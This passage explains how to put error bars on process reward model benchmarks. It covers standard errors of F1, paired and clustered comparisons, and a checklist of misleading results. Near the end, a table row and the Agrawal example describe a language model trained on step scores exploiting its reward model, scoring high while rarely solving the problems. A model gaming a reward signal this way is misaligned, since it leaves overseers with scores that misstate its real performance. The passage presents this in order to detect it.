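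The sixth item matters because a reward model's scores can become less reliable on another model's solutions or on harder problems. On the hard training problems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the judge gave solutions an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

### Calculating the uncertainty

The standard error of a localization F1 follows from those of the two accuracies. With $n_e$ flawed and $n_c$ clean solutions, and assuming that the solutions are independent,

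$$s_e = \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n_e}}, \qquad s_c = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n_c}}$$

$$s_F \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{2c^2}{(e+c)^2}\,s_e\right)^2 + \left(\frac{2e^2}{(e+c)^2}\,s_c\right)^2}$$

The fractions show how much $F$ changes when each accuracy changes slightly. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on Omni-MATH, $e = 0.552$ on 759 flawed solutions and $c = 0.83$ on 241 clean ones:

| | Error accuracy | Correct accuracy |
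|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.0181 | 0.0242 |
| Effect on $F$ of a change of 1 | 0.721 | 0.319 |
| Contribution to the error in $F$ | 0.0130 | 0.0077 |

$F$ is 0.663, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.0130^2 + 0.0077^2} \approx 0.015$. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, from 63.3 to 69.3 on the usual 0–100 scale. Correct accuracy has the larger standard error but contributes less to the standard error of $F$, because $F$ depends more on the lower accuracy.

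### Comparing two models on the same solutions

Overlapping intervals don't mean that two models are tied. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an $F$ of 71.1 on the same solutions, with an interval from 68.2 to 74.0, which overlaps the smaller model's. The evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference instead:

$$s_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho s_A s_B}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the sampling errors of the two scores. If $\rho$ were 0, the 4.8-point gap would have a margin of error of 4.2 points. Models tested on the same solutions tend to misjudge many of the same ones, so $\rho$ is usually positive. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the margin would be about 3.0 points.

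A paired comparison accounts for this correlation by comparing the models solution by solution. It requires results for each solution, which researchers should publish along with the averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the differences between models, their standard errors, and the correlations between scores.

Models that write critiques can also give different answers from run to run, and pairing doesn't remove that noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example with the 164 problems of HumanEval, a coding test. Pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well reduces it to 1 or 2.

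### When several solutions share a problem

Solutions to the same problem are not independent, because a model that misunderstands the problem may misjudge all of them. With $m$ solutions per problem and a correlation of $r$ between results on the same problem, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)r}$$

With three solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.26, which would widen the three-point margin above to almost four points. With 16 solutions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.9. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, notes that accounting for repeated samples can more than triple standard errors.

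Resampling by problem handles this without a formula:

1. Draw problems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the test.
2. Include all the solutions to each drawn problem, repeating them if the problem comes up more than once.
3. Calculate both models' scores and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

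Yeadon and colleagues used this method for their 79 questions, each with three solutions. It also works for AUROC, where one solution appears in many pairs.

Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge on half of ProcessBench and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The judge beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B every time, with an average F1 of 77.2 against 72.2. This shows that the result doesn't depend on which half they used for calibration. But the splits reuse the same solutions, so they aren't 20 independent tests.

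### Signs of a misleading result

| Sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One accuracy is far higher than the other | The model flags almost everything or almost nothing | Compare models at the same correct accuracy, and compare F1 with blind guessing |
| Flags bunch on the last step | The model judges the final answer, not the steps | Compare with the share of labelled errors in the last step, then remove that step and score again |
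| A gain vanishes under another threshold | Tuning favored one model | Tune every model in the same way on separate data, and compare them over a range of thresholds |
| Test problems appear in the training data | The model has memorized problems or solutions | Remove the matching problems and recalculate every model's score |
| Scores rise sharply when the model sees a reference answer | The model compares final answers | Test without the reference, and with a false one |
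| Step scores rise in training but correctness doesn't | The language model exploits the PRM's weaknesses | Check final answers and score the solutions with a second PRM |

The Qwen team found that several PRMs often give their lowest score to the last step, and removing that step helps to interpret this finding. A PRM that detected an earlier error should still flag it when the final answer is missing. If the flag disappears, the PRM was probably relying on the answer.

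Evaluators can also check whether the top model still leads under a different scoring method. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, the paper's own model leads under both ways of calculating step scores.

Overlap with training data is easy to miss because many math datasets draw on the same sources. Zheng and colleagues removed ProcessBench problems from the human-labelled data before training their PRM on it. Pisano and Navigli excluded every model trained on that data from their PRMBench comparison, because PRMBench's solutions come from the same dataset. Matching the text of problems helps, but it won't catch reworded versions.

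Agrawal and colleagues show how a second PRM can reveal a problem in training. On a set of hard problems, the PRM used in training gave an average score of 0.51 to solutions from the model trained only on step scores and 0.20 to VeriGate's. A different PRM gave them 0.03 and 0.14, respectively. Both models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so the higher training score reflected what that particular PRM scored highly rather than better answers.
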